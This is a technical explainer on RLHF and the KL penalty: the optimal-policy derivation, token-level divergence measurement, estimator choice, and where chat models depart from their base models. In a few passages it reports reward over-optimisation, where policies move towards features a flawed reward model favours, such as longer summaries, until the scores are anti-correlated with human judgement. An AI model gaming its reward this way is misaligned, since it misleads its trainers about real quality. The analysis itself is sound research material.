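# What RLHF policies spend KL divergence on: length, style and a few high-divergence tokens

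## RLHF, the reference model and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the language model close to the version it started from. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one stage in a longer training process that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls post-training.

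RLHF changes how a model writes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran RLHF on three preference datasets, and the answers got longer each time. On one dataset, the mean length rose from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. Formatting changes too. Lambert prints two answers to a question about sleeping better: a single sentence from an early language model, and a modern answer with headings, a numbered list, bullet points and a closing rule of thumb. In the training log, all these changes appear as one number, the KL divergence from the starting model, so two runs can end with the same KL even if one has moved probability towards correct answers and the other towards bullet points.

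### From pretraining to the RL step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. He gave the same words to Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, and it replied with two sentences about George W. Bush.

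Much of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example prompts with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe later work copied, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The SFT model already follows the question-and-answer format.

Preference data come next. InstructGPT's labellers saw between four and nine answers to a prompt and ranked them, over 33,000 prompts. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the rankings are noisy evidence of quality. A reward model learns from these rankings to give any answer a score. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and the standard training loss assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

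σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, r the score and σ the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Only differences between scores for the same prompt enter it, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing.

In the RL step, the language model, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It answers fresh prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. A second copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, stays frozen, and the KL penalty applies to the policy's divergence from it.

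### The penalised objective

The KL divergence of the policy π from the reference π_ref, for a prompt x, is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

The term in brackets is the log-ratio of the response y. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A log-ratio of 1 nat means the policy is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the reference to produce y.

The average is over the policy's own samples. As Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of the same book, the penalty is therefore large where the policy puts substantial probability on text that is unlikely under the reference, but small where the policy has merely stopped producing some of the reference's text. If a policy drops answers that make up half of the reference's probability and keeps the rest in their old proportions, each remaining answer doubles in probability and the divergence is log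 2, about 0.69 nats. Averaging over the reference's samples instead would make the divergence infinite.

Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) includes this penalty, and most later work on RLHF has kept it. Some papers, including one by Singhal and colleagues, write the coefficient as λ instead of β. The coefficient sets how much the reward must increase to offset each additional nat of KL divergence. A run's KL budget is the total divergence that it uses or that its designers allow.

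There are two reasons for the penalty. First, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reward alone has a degenerate optimum, a policy that gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring answer. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Second, actual reward models are imperfect. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the penalty to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. When they trained policies at a range of values of β, human ratings first rose as the penalty weakened, then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

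*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) also treats the penalty as a constraint that keeps the policy within a fixed KL distance of the reference. The 2019 work came close to this in practice. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes its controller, which raised β when the measured KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per update. Runs with different random seeds therefore finished at about the same KL distance from the reference. With a fixed β, which is now more common, the final distance depends on how training goes, and can differ between two runs with the same β.

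### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For a single prompt, put −β outside the average:

average reward − β · KL = −β · average over π of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β].

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and dividing by whatever makes the total equal 1:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

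Its logarithm is log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). Substituting this into the bracket turns the objective into

−β · KL(π ‖ π\*) + β · log Z(x).

The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies at π = π\*. *EXACT* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and derives uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective. Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference". When β is large, π\* stays close to the reference, and as β shrinks, π\* concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses. Any response that has zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under π\*, whatever its score.

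Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the equation on which most of the later analysis depends:

log π\*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x).

At the optimum, the log-ratio of a response is its reward divided by β, minus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt. Subtracting the log-ratios of two responses to the same prompt cancels the constant and leaves the difference in their rewards, divided by β.

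In an invented example, the reference model answers a question in plain prose 80% of the time and in bullet points 20% of the time, and the reward model gives the bulleted answer 1 and the prose answer 0. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy uses bullets 65% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.47 nats. With β = 1 the figures are 40% and 0.11 nats, and with β = 0.25 they are 93% and 1.27 nats. The results would be the same if the prose answer were instead a wrong answer and the bulleted one a right answer, with the same reference probabilities and rewards.

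The r in the formula is the reward model's score, so the policy diverges wherever that score is high, whether or not people would endorse it. A reward model can be right about some features and wrong about others. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred the correct summary 97.2% of the time when the alternative reversed the participants' roles. But when labellers had improved a summary with an edit that shortened it, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. A policy optimal for those scores moves probability towards summaries that get the participants' roles right. It also gives longer summaries more probability than the human judgements would support, and both shifts count towards the same KL total.

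Training only approximates the optimal policy π\* given by the formula. Korbak and colleagues observe that π\* may lie outside the set of distributions that a given network architecture can represent, and they distinguish a target that does not match what people want from a policy that fails to reach its target. A trained policy can therefore have log-ratios that match no difference in reward, caused by the optimiser or by one change in the weights affecting many contexts at once. A large divergence on some feature is thus a reason to inspect the reward model, but does not by itself establish a flaw there.

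### DPO and RLVR

Some of the later evidence comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a relative of RLHF that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO substitutes the log-ratio equation into the Bradley–Terry formula, where log Z(x) cancels, leaving a loss that contains only the policy and the reference. β times the log-ratio acts as an implicit reward. The policy learns from a fixed set of pairs and produces no samples during training.

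Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RL step of RLHF but replaces the learned reward model with a checker, such as one that tests whether a mathematical answer is correct. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), RLHF and RLVR have the same objective and optimum and differ only in the source of the reward r. In practice, however, many RLVR recipes set β to zero, and Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models of 2026, were trained with no KL penalty. The optimal-policy formula divides by β, so it does not apply to such runs.

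### Which two models a study compares

In the literature, "what RLHF changed" refers to three different comparisons: the final model against the base model, the final model against the SFT model, and an RLVR model against its base model.

Developers often release both the base and final versions of a model, so these are the easiest to compare. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) states that RLHF-tuned models use more headers, lists and bold type than their base counterparts, but the models may have learned this formatting from SFT examples before RLHF. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) compared the base, SFT and RLHF checkpoints of a Llama model. Average sentence length roughly tripled after SFT and rose further after RLHF. With only the base and RLHF checkpoints, the whole increase could have been mistaken for an effect of RLHF.

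The algebra makes the same point. For any response,

log(π/π_base) = log(π/π_SFT) + log(π_SFT/π_base).

Averaged over the final policy's own responses, the left side is the policy's KL divergence from the base model, and the first term on the right is its divergence from the SFT model, which is the part RLHF added. The last term is SFT's contribution, but it is not the KL divergence between the SFT model and the base, because it is averaged over the final policy's responses instead of the SFT model's. Subtracting a published SFT-to-base KL figure from a published policy-to-base figure therefore does not give RLHF's share, and measuring that share requires the SFT checkpoint.

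Only comparing the final model with its SFT model isolates the divergence RLHF adds, because the policy starts as the SFT model and the KL penalty measures divergence from it. This works only if the SFT model was the actual starting point and RLHF was the only training since. InstructGPT's standard models fall slightly short of the second condition, because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* mixed pretraining updates into the RL step. Tülu 3 went through preference training and then RLVR, so its last checkpoint includes the effects of both.

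Some recipes also replace the reference with the current policy at intervals. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the optimum after k successive rounds is the first reference tilted by exp(k·r/β), which is equivalent to dividing β by k. The KL from the latest reference then measures only the drift since the last replacement. Notation can also mislead, since *EXACT* writes the reference as π_base, and Rafailov and colleagues refer to a "base reference policy" that they later identify as the SFT model.

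Comparing an RLVR model with its base isolates the effect of reinforcement learning when the run began at the base model. Lambert shows one such run, on OLMo-2-7B, with no SFT beforehand and β set to zero. Its reward came from a checker, so the run can't be used to study the flaws of a learned reward model. Comparing DeepSeek R1 with its base mixes the effects of supervised and reinforcement learning, because its developers first fine-tuned the base model on more than 100,000 reasoning samples.

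## Measuring divergence token by token

The KL divergence in a training log is a total over whole responses. Because a language model generates one token at a time, this total splits exactly into one contribution per position. Anyone with both the policy and the reference model can compute these contributions without retraining or human labels.

### The procedure

1. Choose the reference model, which for RLHF is the SFT checkpoint from which the run started. The two models must share a tokeniser, because a comparison at each position needs the same list of possible tokens on both sides.
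2. Sample responses from the policy, several for each prompt, at the temperature that the training run used.
3. Run both models over the same text. Each model reads the prompt and the policy's response in one pass and outputs, at every position, its probabilities for the next token given everything before it. The reference model generates nothing.
4. Record the divergence at every position of the response, including the stop token that ends it.
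5. Sum over the positions of each response, then average over responses and prompts.

Lambert gives a version of this in a few lines of code. It looks up the log probability of each generated token under both models, sums each list and subtracts one sum from the other. Keeping the token values as well as the sums shows where the divergence lies.

Using the full set of probabilities takes more memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 200-token response involves 30 million probabilities per model. The easy solution is to compute the divergence at each position while the probabilities are still in memory and store only that number. Where that is impractical, researchers keep only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which affects the choice of divergence measure.

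### The chain rule

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum:

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the response up to that point. Averaging over the policy's own responses gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_t average over y_<t drawn from π of KL(π(·| x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·| x, y_<t)).

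Each term on the right is the per-token KL at one position, averaged over the texts that the policy might have written before it. The rule is exact and does not assume that tokens are independent. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) states it with the stop token included in the vocabulary, so the decision to end a response contributes to the KL like any other token choice. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states in reinforcement learning terms that a KL penalty at every state is equivalent to a KL penalty on whole trajectories, provided that later steps are not discounted.

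Per-token KL is high where the policy first departs from what the reference model would write and low in the text that follows from that departure, because both models condition on the same preceding text at every position. Suppose the policy opens an answer by announcing five tips, where the reference model would usually have written a paragraph. The divergence is large at the opening. After that, the reference model is also conditioned on the announcement, so it predicts the numerals and line breaks almost as confidently as the policy does. The list therefore adds little to the total, even though it is what a reader notices.

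The earlier example of bullets and prose is an extreme case. If the first token determines the answer's format and both models continue in the same way after it, that token accounts for all 0.47 nats of the divergence (at β = 0.5).

Low divergence at bullet markers is therefore not evidence that RLHF did not change the use of bullet points. Counting bullets in separate samples from the two models would reveal the change. By contrast, if the policy has picked up a habit that the preceding text does not make likely, such as favouring a certain adjective, the divergence recurs wherever that adjective might appear.

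### A 200-token example

Take an invented response of 200 tokens. At the first position, RLHF has raised the probability of one opening token from 0.02 to 0.90 and scaled down all the alternatives in proportion. The per-token KL there is

0.90 · log(0.90/0.02) + 0.10 · log(0.10/0.98) = 3.20 nats.

Each of the other 199 positions is a choice between two tokens, and the probability of the likelier one has gone from 0.95 to 0.96, whatever came before. The per-token KL is

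0.96 · log(0.96/0.95) + 0.04 · log(0.04/0.05) = 0.0011 nats,

or 0.22 nats for all 199 together. The sequence KL is 3.42 nats, and the opening token carries about 93% of it.

Nearly all of the divergence comes from one position, even though every position has changed, because KL grows faster than linearly with a shift in probability. For small shifts it grows roughly with the square, so many slight adjustments add far less divergence than one reversal.

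### Sampled log-ratios and full-vocabulary KL

The measure that takes the least compute is the log-ratio of the token the policy produced. Its average over the policy's samples is the KL divergence, so it is unbiased, but single values are noisy. In the example, the favoured opening token has a log-ratio of 3.81 and the alternatives have −2.28. One response in ten begins with an alternative, and the log-ratios in such a response sum to around −2 nats, even though a KL divergence cannot be negative. Across responses, the total has a mean of 3.42 nats and a standard deviation of about 1.9 nats.

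Full-vocabulary per-token KL removes the part of this noise that comes from sampling the token, because it uses the probabilities of all possible tokens at a position instead of only the sampled one. It is also never negative. In the invented example, every response would give exactly 3.42 nats. In real text some noise remains, because the KL at each position depends on the prefix, which differs between responses.

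Amini and colleagues compared the sampled log-ratio with the full-vocabulary version on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They took 512 short prompts and drew 4,000 continuations for each. With one continuation per prompt, both methods gave a KL estimate of 6.76 nats, but the standard deviation was 0.16 for the sampled log-ratio and 0.11 for the full-vocabulary version. Doubling the number of samples would reduce the standard deviation by about as much. The full-vocabulary version adds little computation, since the model already computes the probabilities in order to sample.

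Full-vocabulary KL is better than the sampled log-ratio for locating divergence. The log-ratio is useful for studying particular words, because its sign shows whether the policy gives a word a higher or lower probability than the reference model does.

### The k1, k2 and k3 estimators

Training code often reports KL through one of three formulas that go back to Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Writing ℓ for the log-ratio of a sampled token, they are

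k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ²/2, k3 = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ.

The first estimator is the plain sampled log-ratio. Schulman describes the second, k2, as good though biased, and this holds when the two models are close. At the 199 quiet positions of the example, its average is only 7% too low. At the opening position, its average is 6.78 nats, more than twice the true 3.20. Ranking positions by k2 therefore exaggerates the peaks.

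The k3 estimator adds a zero-mean term to the log-ratio, which keeps the average correct and makes every value non-negative. It usually varies less than k1, with a standard deviation of 1.1 nats against 1.8 at the opening position. It does badly when a sampled output is very unlikely under the policy but likely under the reference model. A token with probability 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference gets a k3 of about 493. In the film-review experiment, Amini and colleagues applied the formula to whole responses and got an estimate of 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attributed the error in the mean to numerical instability, and the spread to rare negative reviews that were probable under the reference model. Most training libraries apply k3 to individual tokens, where the ratios are smaller but the same weakness remains.

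The choice of formula also affects training, because the optimiser follows the formula's gradient, which can be wrong even when its average is right. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared k1 and k3, each either subtracted from the reward or added to the loss. Only k1 in the reward gave an unbiased gradient of the sequence KL. With k1 in the loss, the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect at any β. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an alternative to PPO that many RLVR projects use, puts k3 in the loss, where the gradient is biased, although training stayed stable in the paper's runs.

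Shah and colleagues left out k2. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the gradient of k2 at a single position is unbiased when the samples come from the current policy. At the opening position, then, k2 misstates the amount of divergence more than the other formulas do, but its gradient is correct on average. It is worth checking how the code implements the penalty before treating the β in a configuration file as the penalty per nat of divergence.

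### JS divergence and base rank

Some token-level studies use Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. Let M be the average of the two next-token distributions. JS is the mean of their two KL divergences from M:

JS = ½ KL(π ‖ M) + ½ KL(π_ref ‖ M).

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a comparison of RLVR models with their base models by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, gives three reasons for preferring Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence to KL. JS treats the two models symmetrically. It cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other might choose, which happens when researchers cut off the tails of the distributions.

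JS separates changed positions from unchanged ones well, but because it is bounded, it ranks large changes poorly. If the opening token in the example had started from a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the KL at that position would rise from 3.20 to 7.96 nats, while JS would rise only from 0.48 to 0.53. JS values also do not sum to the sequence KL, so they cannot be used to calculate shares of the KL budget.

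Base rank is the position of the tuned model's most likely token when the base model's tokens are ordered by probability. A rank of 1 means that the base model would have chosen the same token under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Base rank shows whether the tuned model's choice was already among the base model's top candidates, but it does not measure the size of a shift. In a two-way choice, a token that rises from 0.49 to 0.51 moves from second place to first, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. A rise from 0.50 to 0.99 gives about 0.64 nats, even though the token may already have been first. Computing the rank under the SFT model instead of the base model shows the effect of RLHF alone.

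### How the method changes the apparent concentration

The same 200 tokens look more or less concentrated depending on the measure:

| Measure | Opening position | Other 199 together | Share at the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token KL, in nats | 3.20 | 0.22 | 93% |
| Average k2 | 6.78 | 0.21 | 97% |
| JS divergence | 0.48 | 0.06 | 89% |
| JS after top-p truncation at 0.8 | 0.69 | 0 | 100% |

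Top-p truncation, a common setting for generating text, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, discards the others and rescales the probabilities that remain. At p = 0.8, both models keep only the top token at each of the 199 low-divergence positions, so the small shifts there disappear. At the opening position, the policy also keeps only its most likely token. If that token falls outside the reference model's top 80%, the two distributions share no tokens, so JS reaches its maximum and KL is infinite.

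Truncation thus reduces small divergences to zero and can raise large ones to the limit. It can be the right choice for studying the text that users see, since discarded tokens never appear in it. *Sparse but Critical* uses truncated distributions and reports that the sparsity it finds holds at other values of p and with estimates of the full distributions. Without such a check, part of the sparsity a study finds may come from the truncation.

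A threshold turns the measurements into a count of high-divergence positions. In the example, one position in 200 exceeds 0.1 nats, so 0.5% of positions have high divergence. The count would be the same if every other position had a KL of 0.05 nats instead of 0.0011, but the opening would then account for only 24% of the total. Reports should therefore give both the percentage of positions above the threshold and the percentage of total divergence at those positions. Cut-offs can also vary within a study. *Sparse but Critical* calls a position high when JS is above 0.1. It calls a position low when JS is below 0.1 in its entropy analysis, but below 0.01 in its word comparison.

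Average KL per token can make a policy look closer to the reference even when its total divergence has grown. The example's 3.42 nats average 0.017 per token. Another 200 low-divergence tokens would raise the total to 3.65 nats but lower the average to 0.009. Since RLHF often lengthens answers, a comparison of checkpoints should include the total, the per-token average and the mean response length.

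### The log-ratio as a token's advantage

Measuring divergence per token is informative because, at the optimum of the RLHF objective, a token's log-ratio can be written exactly in terms of reward. The derivation starts from the optimal policy π\* for whole responses, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then normalizes.

Let s be a prefix, meaning the prompt and some part of a response, and let Z(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference model might complete it. Adding up the optimal probabilities of every response that begins with s gives the reference probability of s times Z(s)/Z(x). Doing the same for s followed by the token v, and dividing, gives the optimal probability of v at that point:

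π\*(v|s) = π_ref(v|s) · Z(s+v) / Z(s).

Now write V(s) = β log Z(s) and take logarithms:

β · [log π\*(v|s) − log π_ref(v|s)] = V(s+v) − V(s).

V(s) is the highest value that expected reward minus β times the remaining KL can reach from s onwards. The right-hand side is the advantage of the token v, which is how much choosing v improves the expected outcome. Summing the advantages over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves r(x, y) − V(x), which gives the whole-response equation again.

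In the bullets-and-prose example with β = 0.5, V is 0.41 before the first token, 1 after a bullet and 0 after a prose opening. The bullet's advantage is therefore 0.59, and its log-ratio is 0.59/0.5 = 1.18, which matches the log of 0.65/0.20. Every later token has an advantage of zero because the first token determines the reward.

Reinforcement learning researchers have reached the same result by other routes. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) derives it in a few lines from the standard theory of value functions. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) proves it for every state and action, provided the reference model gives each action some probability, and uses the log-ratio to score an agent's individual steps. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines advantage differently, measuring how good a token is when the reference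 model, not the optimal policy, writes the rest. This advantage equals β times the log-ratio plus an offset that depends only on the prefix, so the offset can be ignored when comparing tokens at the same position but not at different positions.

A token's advantage includes the effect of everything that tends to follow it. An opening word can have a large advantage because it leads to answers that the reward model scores highly, even if the word itself adds nothing to the score. As with whole responses, a large advantage may also reflect a flaw in the reward model.

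### Why trained policies only approximate this

Trained policies miss the token-level optimum for the same reasons they miss the whole-response optimum, and also because training stops early and uses gradient estimates that may be biased. A trained policy still has a log-ratio at every position, and multiplying it by β always gives a number that looks like an advantage. *From r to Q* (2024), which extends DPO to individual tokens, proves that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward. The numbers alone therefore cannot establish that they match the reward used in training.

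Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) provide evidence in *Se-DPO* that the tokens with the largest log-ratios change during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ordinary DPO on 2,000 preference examples at β = 0.1, and followed 200 diagnostic samples through 15 checkpoints. At each checkpoint they ranked the tokens by β times their log-ratio, which is DPO's implicit reward. The top fifth early in training and the top fifth late in training had only 56% of their tokens in common. Two unrelated rankings would share about 20%, so the early values do help predict the later ones, but selecting the top fifth at an early checkpoint would still miss nearly half of the final set.

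The rankings moved closer to those of the final checkpoint as training went on, and Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the implicit reward stabilizes. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the final checkpoint agrees perfectly with itself whether or not the values have converged. Zhao and colleagues also developed a variant of DPO that learns a separate weight, or credit, for each token. In a run of that variant, the top fifth of tokens by learned credit early in training had a 33.6% overlap with the final top fifth. That figure describes the output of a small added network, not the log-ratios.

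Divergence measurements are less reliable at some positions than at others. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much each token's implicit reward varied over the second half of training, and found that this variation had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's entropy at that position. Where the reference model spreads its probability over many tokens, a small change in the policy changes the log-ratio a lot. The correlation was weaker among tokens with large implicit rewards. An analyst with several late checkpoints can average over them, or at least check that a position with high divergence in one checkpoint also has it in the others.

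These results come from a small model trained with DPO. They show that token credit can shift considerably within one run, but it may shift more or less in PPO-based RLHF.

One can check how closely a policy fits the formula by sampling several responses to one prompt, multiplying each response's total log-ratio by β, and plotting the results against the reward model's scores. If the policy is optimal, the points lie on a line with a slope of 1. A loose scatter means the log-ratios reflect something besides the reward, and it is then unsafe to interpret a single token's log-ratio as an advantage.

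Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, applied a check of this kind to ratios that compare a model's probabilities for the same text when its input contains different information about the answer. On competition mathematics, they compared the probabilities given a helpful explanation with those given a plausible but incorrect one. The average token score separated right from wrong solutions at 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, with another model and with the correct answer as the hint, the trajectory scores reached 0.81 to 0.92. This spread is a good reason to run the check before interpreting any log-ratio as credit, although these ratios differ from the one in the RLHF objective.

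### Errors to check for

Repeating the measurement with the checkpoint from which RLHF started in place of the policy is a simple check for mistakes. The divergence should be zero at every position, apart from rounding. If it is not, the reference model is the wrong one, or the code feeds the two models different text.

Someone who uses the wrong reference model has usually used the base model instead of the SFT model. Papers' descriptions of the reference can be misleading. Shah and colleagues say they use the "initial base model" as the reference, but one of their starting models is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained.

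Chat templates wrap each turn of a conversation in special marker tokens, which can affect the measured divergence. The sum should leave out the markers before the response, since they belong to the prompt, but include the stop token, which is part of the response. If the policy and the reference end their turns with different markers, the last position shows a huge divergence that reflects only a difference in notation. If a base model was not trained on the markers, they can disturb its predictions throughout the response. Repeating the comparison with a plain-text prompt format shows how much of the divergence depends on the template.

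A mismatched sampling temperature is harder to spot. Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens even more likely, so text sampled at 0.5 and scored at 1 contains too few of the policy's less likely choices. At the quiet positions of the 200-token example, the leading token would appear 99.8% of the time instead of 96%. Most of the negative log-ratios that offset the small positive ones would be missing, and the 199 positions would appear to contribute 2.0 nats instead of 0.22. Full-vocabulary KL at temperature 1 would still give 0.22 here, although in real text the lower temperature would also change the prefixes. The starting-checkpoint test cannot reveal this error, because identical models assign the same probabilities to any text.

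The k3 estimator also cannot reveal that the policy did not write the text, as with human answers, preference pairs or samples from an earlier checkpoint. If the reference model had written the opening token in the example, the sampled log-ratio would average −2.16 nats, and the negative sign would signal the problem. The k3 estimator would average 6.44, which looks plausible but matches neither the policy's divergence from the reference (3.20) nor the reference's from the policy (2.16). The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* warns that on tokens from any source other than the policy, the result stays non-negative but no longer estimates either KL divergence.

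Amini and colleagues give a correction for samples from a slightly older policy. It weights each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Shah and colleagues point out that these weights vary widely for long responses. When the final checkpoint is available, sampling new responses from it is simpler and more accurate.

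## Which positions and words differ between a chat model and its base model

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of where tuning changes a language model's predictions. It compared chat models with their base models, so the differences it found include the effects of SFT as well as RLHF.

For each of 1,000 prompts, they recorded the chat model's greedy output. They then ran the base model on the same prompt and output to see how it ranked the chat model's token at each position. They call a position unshifted if the base model ranks that token first, marginal if it ranks it second or third, and shifted if it ranks it fourth or lower.

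With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal, so the chat model's token was in the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The other 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5% to 7% that the paper gives for three pairs of 7B models, whose chat versions were Llama-2-Chat, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct. Only Llama-2-Chat had gone through RLHF, but the other two, trained with SFT alone, had similar shares of shifted positions and many of the same shifted words, including "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To". These shifts therefore reflect what happens when developers turn a base model into an assistant, with or without RLHF.

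The shifted tokens mostly organise an answer or set its tone:

| Function | Tokens that often shift |
|---|---|
| Greetings and courtesies | Hello, Thank, Of (course), Great (question), Please, glad |
| List openers | Here (are some), including, 1 |
| Transitions | However, Instead |
| Disclaimers and reminders | must point (out), Rem(ember) |
| Refusals | cannot, sorry, apolog(ize) |

Lin and colleagues count "However" and "Instead" among the safety words, because they often turn an answer away from something harmful or inaccurate. The facts in an answer are mostly at unshifted positions. In one example, the base model also gave its top rank to the word "Chihuahua" and to the tokens for the breed's weight and length.

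The two models also become more alike as the response goes on. KL falls with position, and the base model's probability for the chat model's token rises to nearly 1 by the end. That token's average rank under the base model drops below 5 soon after the fifth token. These KL values do not add up to the sequence KL, because the responses were decoded greedily rather than sampled from the chat model. Averages at late positions include only responses long enough to reach them, so the curve partly reflects which prompts get long answers.

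### Disagreement where the base model is uncertain

The base model's uncertainty predicts many of the shifted positions. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) repeated the comparison with Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B, using 200 prompts each from mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended instructions. On grade-school mathematics problems, the chat model's most likely token differed from the base model's at more than 90% of the positions where the base Llama-2-70B gave its most likely token a probability below 0.1. That probability was below 0.5 at over 80% of shifted positions, but at only 11% of all positions.

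Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because when two tokens have nearly equal probability, their order can change with hardly any KL. Counting only tokens outside the base model's top three partly fixes this. Comparing two base models that differ only in their random seeds would show how much disagreement comes from uncertainty alone.

Chat models of different sizes in the same family often shift towards the same words. Fei and colleagues looked at shifted positions, where the large chat model's token is outside the large base model's top three, and checked whether that token was in the top three of the family's smallest chat model. For Llama 2 and Gemma 2 it was there between 58% and 88% of the time, depending on the task, and for OLMo between 38% and 47%.

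### Why later positions look unchanged

The simplest explanation for the falling curve is that tuning selects among texts the base model could already write. Suppose that after a question, 2% of the texts a base model might write are assistant-style answers, and that tuning makes the model write only those, in the same proportions as before. Each such answer becomes 50 times as likely, so its log-ratio is log 50, or 3.9 nats, whether it has 20 tokens or 2,000. Because the per-token KL adds up to this fixed total, it must fall over a long response. As in the earlier example of the five tips, most of it falls on the few tokens that show what kind of text is being written. Lin and colleagues note that the opening "Thank you for asking! The" is enough to get a fluent answer from an untuned model.

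Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call this tendency to continue in the manner of the preceding text autoregressive consistency. In their formal definition, for any small number ε there is a position after which the base model gives every next token of a response a probability above 1 − ε. They use it to explain why training changes late positions so little, even when the training examples contain whole responses:

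1. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts the logits to probabilities. When one token already has a probability above 1 − ε, small changes to the logits barely move the probabilities. The matrix of these effects has a norm below √(2ε).
2. If C is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the model's weights, the next-token probabilities respond to the weights by less than C√(2ε).
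3. The gradients of SFT and DPO are sums over positions, and each term contains this response. Late positions therefore contribute little to the update.
4. A small update leaves the late positions nearly certain, so the argument applies again at the next step with a slightly larger ε. With a small enough learning rate and a fixed number of steps, the late distributions stay close to the base model's.

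In SFT, the loss pushes the target token's logit up with a strength equal to one minus the token's current probability, so a target with probability 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, and one with probability 0.97 gets a push of 0.03.

Real responses satisfy the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each next token. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the limit in step 2 is C, which holds for any distribution and so implies no reduction. But an average of 0.5 can combine open choices with nearly certain tokens, and the argument applies only to the nearly certain tokens. Lyu and colleagues claim support only for a softer version of the assumption.

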